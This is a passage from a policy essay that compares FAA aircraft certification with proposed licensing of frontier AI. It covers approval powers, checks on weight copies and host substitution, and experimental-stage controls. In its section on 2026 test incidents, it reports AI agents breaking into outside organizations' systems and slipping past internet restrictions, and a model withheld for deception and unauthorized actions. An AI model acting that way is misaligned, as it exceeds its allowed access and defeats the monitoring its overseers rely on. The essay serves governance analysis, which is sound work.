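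Anthropic has a reasonable case for caution, but it supports delaying an FAA-style approval system and doesn't justify describing the current proposal as one. Anthropic says that independent evaluation is immature, and it worries that a government could use broad powers to favor some companies. An agency without reliable tests might well approve or refuse models arbitrarily. Lawmakers could also start with weaker powers and strengthen them as testing improves.

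In the bank example, the framework would also place nearly all the duties on the developer. The bank, its employee, its customers and the compute provider would not need licenses. A $5,000 refund to a fraudster would fall outside all four risks in any case.

### OpenAI's proposal and the executive order

Carpenter and Ezell of Harvard University define approval regulation as a regulator's power both to require a company to test its product and to decide from the results whether the company may go ahead. They argue that the two powers reinforce each other, because a company tests more carefully when it needs the regulator's permission. Anthropic's framework requires testing but not permission.

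OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, also separates the two. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safety measures but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

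In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary named after OpenAI's document, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects that an evaluator without the power to refuse "is not really a gate". She accepts that publicity and liability for severe harms could be enough for most of the framework, but they would be weakest against a catastrophe, which a lawsuit cannot undo. She also points out that the deadline would make the system least effective when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

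OpenAI's rule would protect developers from the kind of delays that staff shortages can cause at the FAA, but a developer with a dangerous model would benefit if the evaluator ran out of time.

On June 2, the date on OpenAI's proposal, the US government adopted a weaker system. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

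The order says that nothing in this section authorizes a mandatory license or other permission for releasing a model. This prevents officials from treating the voluntary review as a legal basis for licensing but does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law. The government also has other powers, such as export controls, which it used against Anthropic the same month.

The choice of agency also affects expertise and transparency. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to oversee safety, while the White House gave the job of evaluating risks to the NSA. The NSA has unusual expertise in cyberattacks, but classified tests would make it hard for the public or a rival developer to check whether the agency treated every company alike. The FAA publishes its airworthiness standards, so an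 applicant can see most of the requirements in advance.

| System | Testing before release | Can the government refuse permission? | Powers after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certificate | Required, with FAA findings of compliance | Yes | Amend, suspend or revoke the certificate |
| *Certified Safe* | Required, after a separate approval for training | Yes | Suspend or revoke certification, or fine the developer |
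| Anthropic | Required of the developer; outside review need not come first | No, but it could ban further releases after a violation | Fines and, in extreme cases, limits on use |
| OpenAI | Required, by CAISI, unless it misses the deadline | No | Penalties for breaking transparency, reporting and safety duties |
| White House | Voluntary, for cyber capabilities | No | None added by the voluntary framework |

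### Who would examine the models?

All the 2026 corporate proposals rely on outside evaluators, who would do some of the work that designees do for the FAA. Amodei comes closest to the aviation arrangement by suggesting that a government agency could test models itself, or authorize private organizations to do so and inspect them. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify the organizations that conduct periodic technical assessments. Anthropic suggests exploring a license for evaluators, which would be the only license in its framework. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency.

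Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators would be more independent than many FAA designees. They could not have a financial interest in the developer, whereas a designee may be on the manufacturer's payroll. But the developer would normally choose its own evaluator, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for a lenient one. It suggests the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones in high-stakes cases.

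An evaluator would also have less authority than a designee. When a designee finds that a wing complies, the finding counts toward the type certificate, and the FAA remains responsible for the system. An evaluator under Anthropic's framework would publish an opinion. An agency could use a finding of significant risk of catastrophe as grounds for action, but a favorable opinion would not count as approval.

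Khan doubts that the private evaluators are necessary. Too few organizations are qualified to do the work, and developing more would take years. Governments usually turn to outside assessors when they have too many products to examine, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess their models directly and would not depend on those companies for fees. The staff would still need to be experts, and many people with the right experience work for those companies.

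### What exactly would the certificate approve?

A regulator must also decide what counts as the design. Drawings and specifications mostly define an aircraft's design, but an AI system's design could be the weights alone, or it could also include the safety filters, the standing instructions and the tools the model can use.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation may fit frontier AI poorly, and one of their main reasons is that the product is hard to define. A drug regulator can usually identify a particular molecule, which is the same whoever takes it, but a model's behavior can change a great deal with its instructions and tools. Several organizations may also control different parts of an AI system, as the developer and the bank do in the refund example.

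*Certified Safe* proposes certifying the model but not the applications that others build with it. This is practical because the regulator could examine one model instead of thousands of applications. Certifying the model also suits the most serious risks. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator should know what it can do without its safety filters, since anyone who stole the model could remove them.

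But the bank would learn little about its refund agent from a certificate for the weights. The weights cannot pay anyone until the bank connects them to a payment tool. Even a thorough test of the model would not reveal that the bank had failed to enforce its $200 limit.

The regulator could instead certify the complete agent. Its examiners would try to talk the agent into paying $5,000, and they would probably find the missing limit quickly. But every bank, shop and clinic with an agent would then need its own approval. The bank might also have to apply again each time an employee rewrote the agent's instructions, and a rewrite may take ten minutes.

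OpenAI's proposal includes both approaches in a limited form. CAISI's evaluation before release would cover a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risks of the deployed system. For AI on government computers, OpenAI wants evaluations of systems "as deployed", with their safeguards and controls. This kind of evaluation is easier for an agency that buys a few important systems than for a regulator responsible for the whole economy.

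An AI certificate can name a configuration, meaning a particular version of the weights with particular safeguards, and list its permitted uses, much as a type certificate includes operating limits. This is also a good reply to the objection that AI has no clear product to certify. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that the law helps define what a drug regulator regulates, through categories such as "Investigational New Drug", and an AI law could create its own category in the same way.

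Aviation also certifies some components separately from the machine that contains them. An engine has its own type certificate, but the aircraft manufacturer must still show that the engine works safely in its aircraft. A developer's AI model could be treated like the engine. A regulator might then require a second approval only for especially dangerous applications, such as control of a power grid, and let other users, such as a bank, rely on the developer's certificate.

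In the bank example, the type certificate might cover the model's weights and the developer's safety filters. Its data sheet could permit customer service agents to look up balances and block cards, but to pay refunds only if software outside the model enforced a limit. The bank would have broken that condition, much as an airline does when it loads a jet beyond its maximum weight, and investigators would know where to look first.

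Permitted uses are harder to enforce when they depend on purpose. A drug regulator gets help from doctors, who decide who should take a drug, and from insurers, which decide what they will pay for. But no one checks a customer's request for help with a cyberattack before it reaches the bank's agent. Even if the data sheet limited the model to customer service, the developer would still have to make the model refuse such requests, and the regulator would have to test whether it did.

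Even a limit enforced in software can fail if the regulator writes it badly. Suppose the bank does enforce a $200 limit on each refund, as the data sheet requires. The fraudster could still persuade the agent to pay 25 refunds of $200, and the bank would lose $5,000 without leaving the approved configuration. The certificate would then need correcting, and every other deployer relying on the same limit would need to know.

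## The production and airworthiness certificates: what exact copying changes

A type certificate for the bank's model might approve a set of weights, the developer's safety filters and a list of permitted uses. The bank would still need to know that the model answering its customers was the approved one. Aviation uses production and airworthiness certificates for this purpose, because workers build each jet separately and can get one wrong. A computer can copy a file of weights perfectly, so an AI regulator could skip much of this checking. But a perfect copy can still behave differently when run, and a thief who copies the file has a finished product.

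### What the FAA checks at the factory

Section 21.137 of the aviation rules, which LegalFix's *Quality system* reproduces, requires a manufacturer's quality system to ensure that each product conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The manufacturer must control its drawings, suppliers and manufacturing processes, and track which inspections each part has passed. It must also deal with parts that don't match the design, correct the cause, and collect reports of problems with aircraft in service.

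The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows the FAA to inspect suppliers' plants as well as the manufacturer's own. Along with the production certificate, the FAA issues a production limitation record, which lists the products the factory may build.

The airworthiness certificate applies the same two tests to each finished jet: whether it conforms to the approved design and whether it is in safe condition. There would be little need for either the production or the airworthiness certificate if jets built from the same drawings were always identical.

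### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed the jet safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and hears appeals from certificate holders, traced the blowout to Boeing's factory.

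The approved design used four bolts to stop the plug from sliding upward. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), the supplier Spirit AeroSystems recorded installing them in July 2023, then shipped the fuselage to Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington. On September 1, Boeing workers found faults in five rivets beside the plug. A mechanic working for Spirit recorded replacing the rivets, but Boeing inspectors found the old ones under a coat of paint. Spirit said he had confused the jet with another he was working on that day.

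Workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug to replace the rivets. Boeing's procedure required a removal record listing the steps and inspections needed to put everything back, but somebody opened the plug on September 18 without creating one. Only one of the five door workers the NTSB interviewed had ever opened such a plug, and he was on leave on September 18 and 19. Somebody closed the plug without its bolts on the evening of September 19, when no member of the door team was on duty.

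Because there was no removal record, nobody inspected the closed plug. The next day, an inspector approved the paperwork for the rivet repair after confirming that someone had signed off every step. She didn't look at the jet, and by then interior panels covered the plug.

The plug crept upward over the next 154 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. It moved by fractions of an inch, too little for a crew to notice in a routine preflight inspection. Michigan Public (2025) reported that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident.

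The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed. Workers had failed to follow the removal procedure properly for at least ten years. The FAA had audited the quality system in June 2023, three months before the bolts went missing. Boeing's files showed 62 other occasions since 2018 when workers opened or removed a plug, all with the right records, but a search of those files was unlikely to find any undocumented cases.

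A better design review would not have prevented the accident, because the design included the bolts. The FAA's goal is for each safety-critical system on an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to the National Research Council. But an engineer's calculation for a plug with four bolts doesn't apply if the bolts are missing, and only an inspection of that particular jet could have revealed that they were.

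### Ten defective copies or a thousand?

Copying a file has no assembly step in which a worker could leave out four bolts. A developer can compute a hash of its approved weights, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the whole file. Changing even one bit almost always changes the hash, so if the hash of the copy on the bank's server matches the developer's, the two files are the same for all practical purposes.

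A regulator that has tested one copy thoroughly would therefore learn nothing more about the weights by testing another. Running a test once on each of 1,000 copies is equivalent to running it 1,000 times on one copy. On this argument, the type certificate covers what the production and airworthiness certificates would, and the regulator only has to check that each copy's hash matches the approved model's.

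Exact copying also makes a missed defect much worse. Suppose a factory builds 1,000 jets, each with an independent 1% chance of a dangerous defect. The expected number of defective jets is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the factory will usually build between 4 and 16 defective jets.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a model's weights contain a dangerous defect, and companies run 1,000 copies. The expected number of defective copies is still 10, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000, because every copy has the same weights. The standard deviation is √(1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

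Some defects fall in between. Suppose ten data centers run 100 copies each, and each data center has an independent 1% chance of a setup error that affects all its copies. The average number of affected copies is again 10, and the standard deviation is √(10 × 100² × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31.

| How the defects arise | Expected defective copies | Standard deviation | Chance that no copy is defective |
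|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each copy | 10 | 3 | 0.004% |
| In all 100 copies at a data center | 10 | 31 | 90% |
| In all 1,000 copies at once | 10 | 100 | 99% |

Aviation has all three kinds of defect. A missing bolt belongs in the top row, a week of badly drilled holes in the middle row and a weak bracket in the bottom row. Only the bottom row matters for AI weights, so a regulator should spend its inspection budget differently. If a thorough inspection always finds the defect, the FAA must inspect all 1,000 jets to catch every missing bolt, while an AI regulator gets the full benefit from inspecting one copy.

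No inspection is perfect. If a jet or a model has a 1% chance of being defective, and inspection catches 90% of defects, an average of one jet in 1,000 will go into service with a defect. For a model with 1,000 exact copies, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all of them will go into service with the defect.

A defective copy doesn't fail on every request. The bank's agent might answer thousands of customers correctly before a fraudster finds the wording that gets it to pay. The fraudster can then try the same wording on every other deployer's agent, whereas a loose bolt on one jet doesn't loosen the bolts on the rest. This is a good reason to make the type certificate harder to get when copying is perfect.

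### How identical weights can behave differently

The collapse argument is correct about the weights, but they do nothing on their own. To answer a customer, a data center must load them onto chips, run inference software that uses them to produce text one piece at a time, and route each request to one of many servers. The operator may also quantize the weights, storing each with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

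Anthropic had trouble with three of these steps in August and September 2025, when three separate faults made Claude's answers worse (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

One fault, which began on August 5, sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how servers shared the load raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests often went to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

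On August 25, Anthropic also introduced a bad setting on its Google chips, and answers to English questions occasionally included Thai or Chinese characters as a result. A third fault arose when new code for choosing the next piece of text exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. The bug could remove the most likely choice from consideration. Whether it did so depended on factors such as which operations had run beforehand, so the same request might work once and fail the next time.

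Anthropic attributed the whole problem to its infrastructure, so hashes of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. Its own quality tests also failed to detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which resembles checking an aircraft in service more than approving its design.

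The routing and settings faults affected groups of servers, as in the middle row of the table. A regulator could therefore learn something by testing the same weights on each kind of chip and in each data center, but would learn little from testing two identical servers in the same rack.

### Hosts that change the model

Anthropic wanted its servers to run the approved model properly. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model may want to compress it to save money, and its customers see only the text they receive.

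In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to check from the outside whether a host's model matches a reference copy. They collected answers to the same prompts from both and compared them character by character. If the host's answers differed from the reference answers more than answers from the same source differed from each other, the test rejected the claim that both came from the same model. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change, including compression and hidden watermarks.

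The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. Eleven services gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's services failed, as did three of Amazon's four, while all of Microsoft Azure's passed. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang was a co-founder of Together AI, whose services also passed. The researchers disclosed this connection and said they had not shared the results with any host before publication.

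The differences were sometimes large. On one task, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. The services have changed since 2024, so these results aren't a guide to today's hosts, but they are evidence that such a check can work.

A different answer isn't always worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between a host's distance from the reference and the change in its score on programming problems. A regulator would have to decide how much difference to allow, as aircraft manufacturers do. The NTSB notes that the door plug's seal was 0.01 inches out of tolerance when it reached Spirit's factory in Wichita, Kansas. Spirit's engineers reviewed the seal, decided it would work as intended and left it alone.

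*Token Arena* (2026) uses such tolerances for AI. It compares a host's outputs with those of the developer's own service and scores the match out of 100. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, 95 to 99.5 as "drifted", and anything lower as compressed or modified. A host that openly labels its model as compressed receives no penalty.

An average score can hide rare but serious errors. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) therefore measures a host's extreme deviations separately, and suggests they may matter more in long tasks. The bank could not accept an agent that writes excellent replies but occasionally adds a zero to a refund.

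### Catching substitution from the outside

A dishonest host could also send some requests to a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one. This is harder to detect when only a fraction of the answers come from the substitute, because honest hosts' answers also differ. Hosts choose different settings for randomness and repetition, and many add their own standing instructions.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that tries to allow for this. The auditor runs the claimed model privately and measures how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. The test then adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as more randomness, and counts the answers that still look out of place.

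TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 services that it had classified as honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. It also simulated hosts that sent 10% of requests to a different model. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. The test was weakest when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. In one combination, with the earlier release running on its developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the substitution. An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues caught none of the main substitutions in this comparison, because allowing for all the honest variation had made it too insensitive. TokenRhythm was comparing its own method with a rival's, so the result needs independent confirmation.

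Compression is also hard to detect reliably. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a test could distinguish a version with 4 bits per weight from one with 16 with some models and questions but not others.

An agent's choice of tools may reveal more about which model version it runs on than its text does. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each available tool in fixed situations, and its test distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions evaluated. An auditor could present the bank's agent with invented customers and record whether it looked up a balance, blocked a card or asked the employee for help.

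Substitution seems to be common among unauthorized resellers, which offer access to closed models in countries where the developers don't sell it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a failed check is evidence of substitution, not proof, and doesn't establish what the reseller intended. They also found 187 academic papers that had relied on such resellers.

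Unlike these researchers, a regulator could enter the data center, check the hash of the loaded weights, read the settings and see where requests go. Outside tests would still be useful as surprise checks, since an operator could show inspectors one server and send customers' requests to another. Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust, and *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes one way for a host to prove that it ran the claimed model without revealing the weights. Older methods were far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite one from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

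### Part numbers and combined approvals

Aviation already deals with exact copies, because much of a modern jet's equipment runs on software. When an airline updates a flight computer, a mechanic loads a file with its own part number. The computer recalculates a short check code to confirm that the file arrived intact, and the mechanic compares the part number with the list approved for that jet. Nobody reviews the program again for each jet, because the FAA accepted the evidence for it in an earlier design approval.

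This routine works because the FAA approves the software for particular hardware. DO-178C, the industry standard the FAA accepts for airborne software, includes tests on the type of computer that will run the program. The check code mainly catches accidental damage, since an attacker who altered the file could calculate a matching code. Some newer jets therefore also require a digital signature, which only someone with the manufacturer's secret key can produce.

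An AI regulator could give each approved configuration its own part number, which would have to cover more than the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a model's name is not enough to tie a safety claim to the configuration a host actually runs. A fine-tuned model would also need a new number.

| What can differ | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
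| Weights | A server still has last year's version | Compare the hash with the approved one |
| Numerical precision | The host stores 4 bits per weight instead of 16 | List the permitted precision, and compare answers with a reference copy |
| Inference software | A compiler bug removes the likeliest choice | Test each software release |
| Hardware | One kind of chip has a bad setting | Test each kind of chip |
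| Routing | Requests go to servers set up for another purpose | Test the live service continuously |

Operators update inference software far more often than Boeing redesigns a door plug, so a regulator that had to approve every update would quickly become a bottleneck. It could instead issue the equivalent of a small production certificate, approving the operator's procedure for testing updates, releasing them to a few users first and reversing them if something goes wrong.

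Aviation has a document that approves a design and its production together. For some standard equipment, such as collision-avoidance computers, the FAA publishes a technical standard order, which sets a minimum performance standard. A manufacturer that meets the standard can receive a technical standard order authorization. The FAA's *Production Approval Procedures* (2025) lists the authorization as a production approval, alongside the production certificate, and Part 21 defines it as a design approval too. Installing the computer in a particular jet needs separate approval.

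A similar authorization would suit a developer that runs its own model. It could cover the weights, the inference software and the update procedure, while the bank would remain responsible for how it connected the model to its refund tool. An outside host should have a separate approval, since the developer may know nothing about how the host compresses the model or routes requests. The developer's combined approval would still depend on a performance standard, and there is no agreed standard for a frontier model.

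### Who may make a copy?

The production certificate also limits who may manufacture an aircraft, and the difficulty of building an airliner helps enforce this limit. Someone who stole every drawing of the Chicago jet would still need a plant, specialized tools, suppliers and thousands of skilled workers. Even then, the aircraft would have no airworthiness certificate, so an airline could not legally fly it.

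An AI model's weights are both the design and the product. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up one terabyte, and a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Compressing it to 4 bits per weight would cut the time to about an hour. The thief would still need powerful chips to run the model, but could skip the long and costly training.

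Hashes would not help much after a theft. They let an honest operator prove that it has the approved weights, but a thief has no reason to show anyone a hash. Changing one weight slightly would also produce a completely different hash while barely changing the model's behavior.

Controlling who may manufacture therefore means controlling who can get at the weights. A regulator would need to know how many places store them, which employees can read them, and whether anyone would notice a terabyte of data being copied out. The duty to protect the weights should fall on every company that holds a full copy, because a thief needs only the least secure one. If the bank's developer guards its own facility well but sends a copy to a careless cloud company, the security at its own facility does little to prevent theft. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control.

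The timing of security checks also has to change. When an aircraft manufacturer licenses its design to another company, the FAA can audit the new factory before the first jet leaves it, and the drawings do little harm in the meantime. A cloud company can make working copies of a model the same day it receives the weights, so a regulator would have to check the company's security before the transfer. The developer's own security must be in place even earlier, before training starts.

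## Experimental certificates: models in training, testing and internal use

A new AI model can be dangerous before release even if nobody steals it. Its developer may run it for months in training, in tests and in its own offices, and an agent with access to tools can do damage in any of these settings. Aircraft manufacturers have a similar problem, because they have to flight-test a new jet before it can get a type certificate.

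The FAA issues experimental certificates, which let an uncertified jet fly under conditions that protect people on the ground. An AI regulator whose powers began at public release could not set similar conditions for models still being tested, and in 2026 AI models under test broke into the systems of outside organizations.

### How an uncertified jet can fly legally

An experimental certificate is an airworthiness certificate issued for specific purposes. eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists them. One is research and development, which includes testing new design concepts, equipment and uses for aircraft. Another is showing compliance, which covers the flights that produce evidence for a type certificate. A manufacturer can also get an experimental certificate to train its own crews.

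eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* requires the applicant to state the purpose of the experiment, the estimated time or number of flights, and the areas where the flights will take place. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can demand any further information it needs to protect the public. A certificate for research or for showing compliance lasts three years unless the FAA sets a shorter period, and the holder can renew it.

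Under the rules reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*, the pilot may fly the jet only for its stated purpose, and an airline can't use it to carry paying passengers. eCFR's *Flight test areas* restricts flight tests to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The jet must stay in its assigned area until the manufacturer has shown that it is controllable at all normal speeds and in every planned maneuver, and has no hazardous features. Even then, it needs special permission to fly over densely populated areas. The law firm Shackelford notes that the pilot must also tell the control tower that the aircraft is experimental.

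If the jet's airport is next to a city, the FAA's instructions require the inspector to make sure the route of the first flight exposes the fewest people and the least property to danger. The route must also give the pilot a reasonable chance of making an emergency landing without hurting anyone else. If no route meets these conditions, the inspector can prohibit flights from that airport and advise the manufacturer to move the jet.

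The FAA doesn't have to watch every test. Before letting the jet leave its test area, the agency may accept a pilot's statement in the maintenance records that the jet is controllable. If the agency has doubts, it can also observe flights or inspect the jet.

These rules allow a good deal of risk to the test pilot, who has chosen the job. Most of the limits are on where the jet may go, because people living near the airport haven't agreed to that risk.

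### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the live production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

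OpenAI tightened its controls in August. In September, an agent still got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This was much less serious than breaking into a company, but OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

A certificate required only at public release would not have applied to these tests, even for a model already on sale. The certificate would approve the public version in normal use, and a developer may switch off the safety filters for a hacking test.

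If a manufacturer wants to test an unapproved change on a certificated jet, the FAA replaces the jet's standard airworthiness certificate with an experimental one. It returns the original after confirming that the jet again matches an approved design. An AI developer could instead test a separate copy of the weights while the bank's agent kept working.

The incidents are strong evidence that testing can harm outsiders. They are weaker evidence that a license would have prevented the harm, because an official reviewing the plan for the July test might have trusted OpenAI's isolation measures as much as OpenAI did.

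An inspection could still have found at least one weakness. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, including frontier training runs and employees' use of coding agents. It had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools. An inspector could have requested a list of the unmonitored work, and would have had good reason to ask what those models could reach.

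### What an experimental AI certificate might require

Suppose the developer of the bank's model is training a successor and builds a mock bank, with invented customers and money, where the new model can practice handling refunds. An experimental certificate could name the model, the purpose and period of the tests, and any outside systems the model may reach. At this stage, there would normally be none. The developer would have to show that the mock bank is isolated and that someone is monitoring the model and can stop it.

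As evidence accumulated, the regulator could relax the limits, perhaps letting a few employees use the model and then letting selected customers try it. An aircraft manufacturer can similarly demonstrate an experimental jet to possible buyers, but the US Code of Federal Regulations normally requires at least 50 hours of flying first.

OpenAI now uses a version of this sequence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it isn't yet confident in the model's behavior. But OpenAI itself sets these requirements and decides whether it has met them.

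A certificate for training would also have to cover a model that keeps changing. A jet stays the same between flights unless someone alters it, whereas a model may learn to write working attack software halfway through a training run. Three years would be far too long for such a certificate to last. The regulator could instead require a new review whenever the model passed a set level of capability.

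### Safety cases, embedded evaluators and risk reports

The training approval in *Certified Safe* would at least make the developer prepare its security in time, but the regulator would have only predictions to judge.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

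A safety case is useful when there is no agreed list of requirements, because the developer must explain why its system is safe. It also gives the developer considerable freedom to choose which dangers to discuss. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 (Bu) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes several checks in OpenAI's guidelines on the company's own optimism. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A newly discovered problem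 that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

These rules are demanding, and OpenAI has accepted some commercial cost for safety. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes acted without permission. But the leaders who can veto training all work for OpenAI, and some are also responsible for its research. They may find it harder to stop a training run when a competitor is about to release a better model.

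Outside evaluators embedded at a developer would have less reason to hesitate. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Wallstreetcn reported on September 23 that OpenAI would let outside organizations assess safety while it trained and developed models.

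An embedded evaluator could watch a test in progress and ask about a strange result the same day. But unlike an FAA designee, an evaluator who found an unsafe test might only be able to complain. The evaluator should be able to stop the test, or at least call a regulator who can.

The risk reports in Anthropic's June proposal would cover models used only internally if they are substantially riskier than the developer's public models. The reports would be useful for judging a developer's general precautions, but a report due every six months could arrive long after a dangerous test. The power to block a model would apply only to deployment.

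Anthropic's proposed duty to report serious incidents might not cover a case in which an AI agent broke into another company's systems during a test but hurt nobody and did little damage. The duty covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

Existing law has some effect on internal models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models regulated under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. It applies its risk assessments to internal models "in some cases", where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

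OpenAI also wants binding rules. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety regulation based on capabilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that by December 1 the company had proposed shared capability thresholds, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed one. The proposal left open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

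OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers can measure it during training, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A regulator would need a common test that it could run itself.

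| Remedy | When it applies | Who could stop the work? | Status on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training (*Certified Safe*) | Before and during training | A government board | Proposal |
| Safety cases | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues | OpenAI's senior leaders | Company policy at OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | During training and testing | The developer, unless evaluators get that power | Commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI |
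| Risk reports on internal models (Anthropic) | At least every six months | Nobody, since the blocking powers cover only deployment | Proposal, although existing law has some effect on internal models |
| Shared capability thresholds (OpenAI) | Before a model crosses a threshold | Undecided | Proposal |

### Would licensing slow down safety research?

Researchers need to run powerful models to find out how the models misbehave, so requiring a license for research could delay safety work as well as other work. A small safety team might be slowed more than a large product team, which can afford staff to handle the paperwork.

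OpenAI's experience in August supports part of this objection. The company reported that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused any work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that could access the internet, and reviewed each project before letting it resume. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which reduced the delay but did not prevent it. Monitoring also raised the computing costs of the work it covered by about 20%.

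The FAA checks that the purpose of a test flight is on its list of permitted purposes, but "research and development" is a broad category, and the agency doesn't decide whether a new wing is worth testing. One certificate can cover many flights, and even several research programs. An AI regulator could similarly approve a secure testing environment once, then let researchers run whatever experiments they liked inside it without reading every proposal.

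This would remove much of the paperwork but not the cost of the secure environment, which caused many of OpenAI's delays. Making developers pay that cost would still be fair when their tests could harm other people. A legal requirement would also help with OpenAI's complaint that it had paused its work without knowing whether competitors were following comparable standards. The rules should exempt models too weak to do serious damage, so that a university group studying a small model doesn't need the same precautions as a company testing a model skilled at hacking.

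### Open water and network settings

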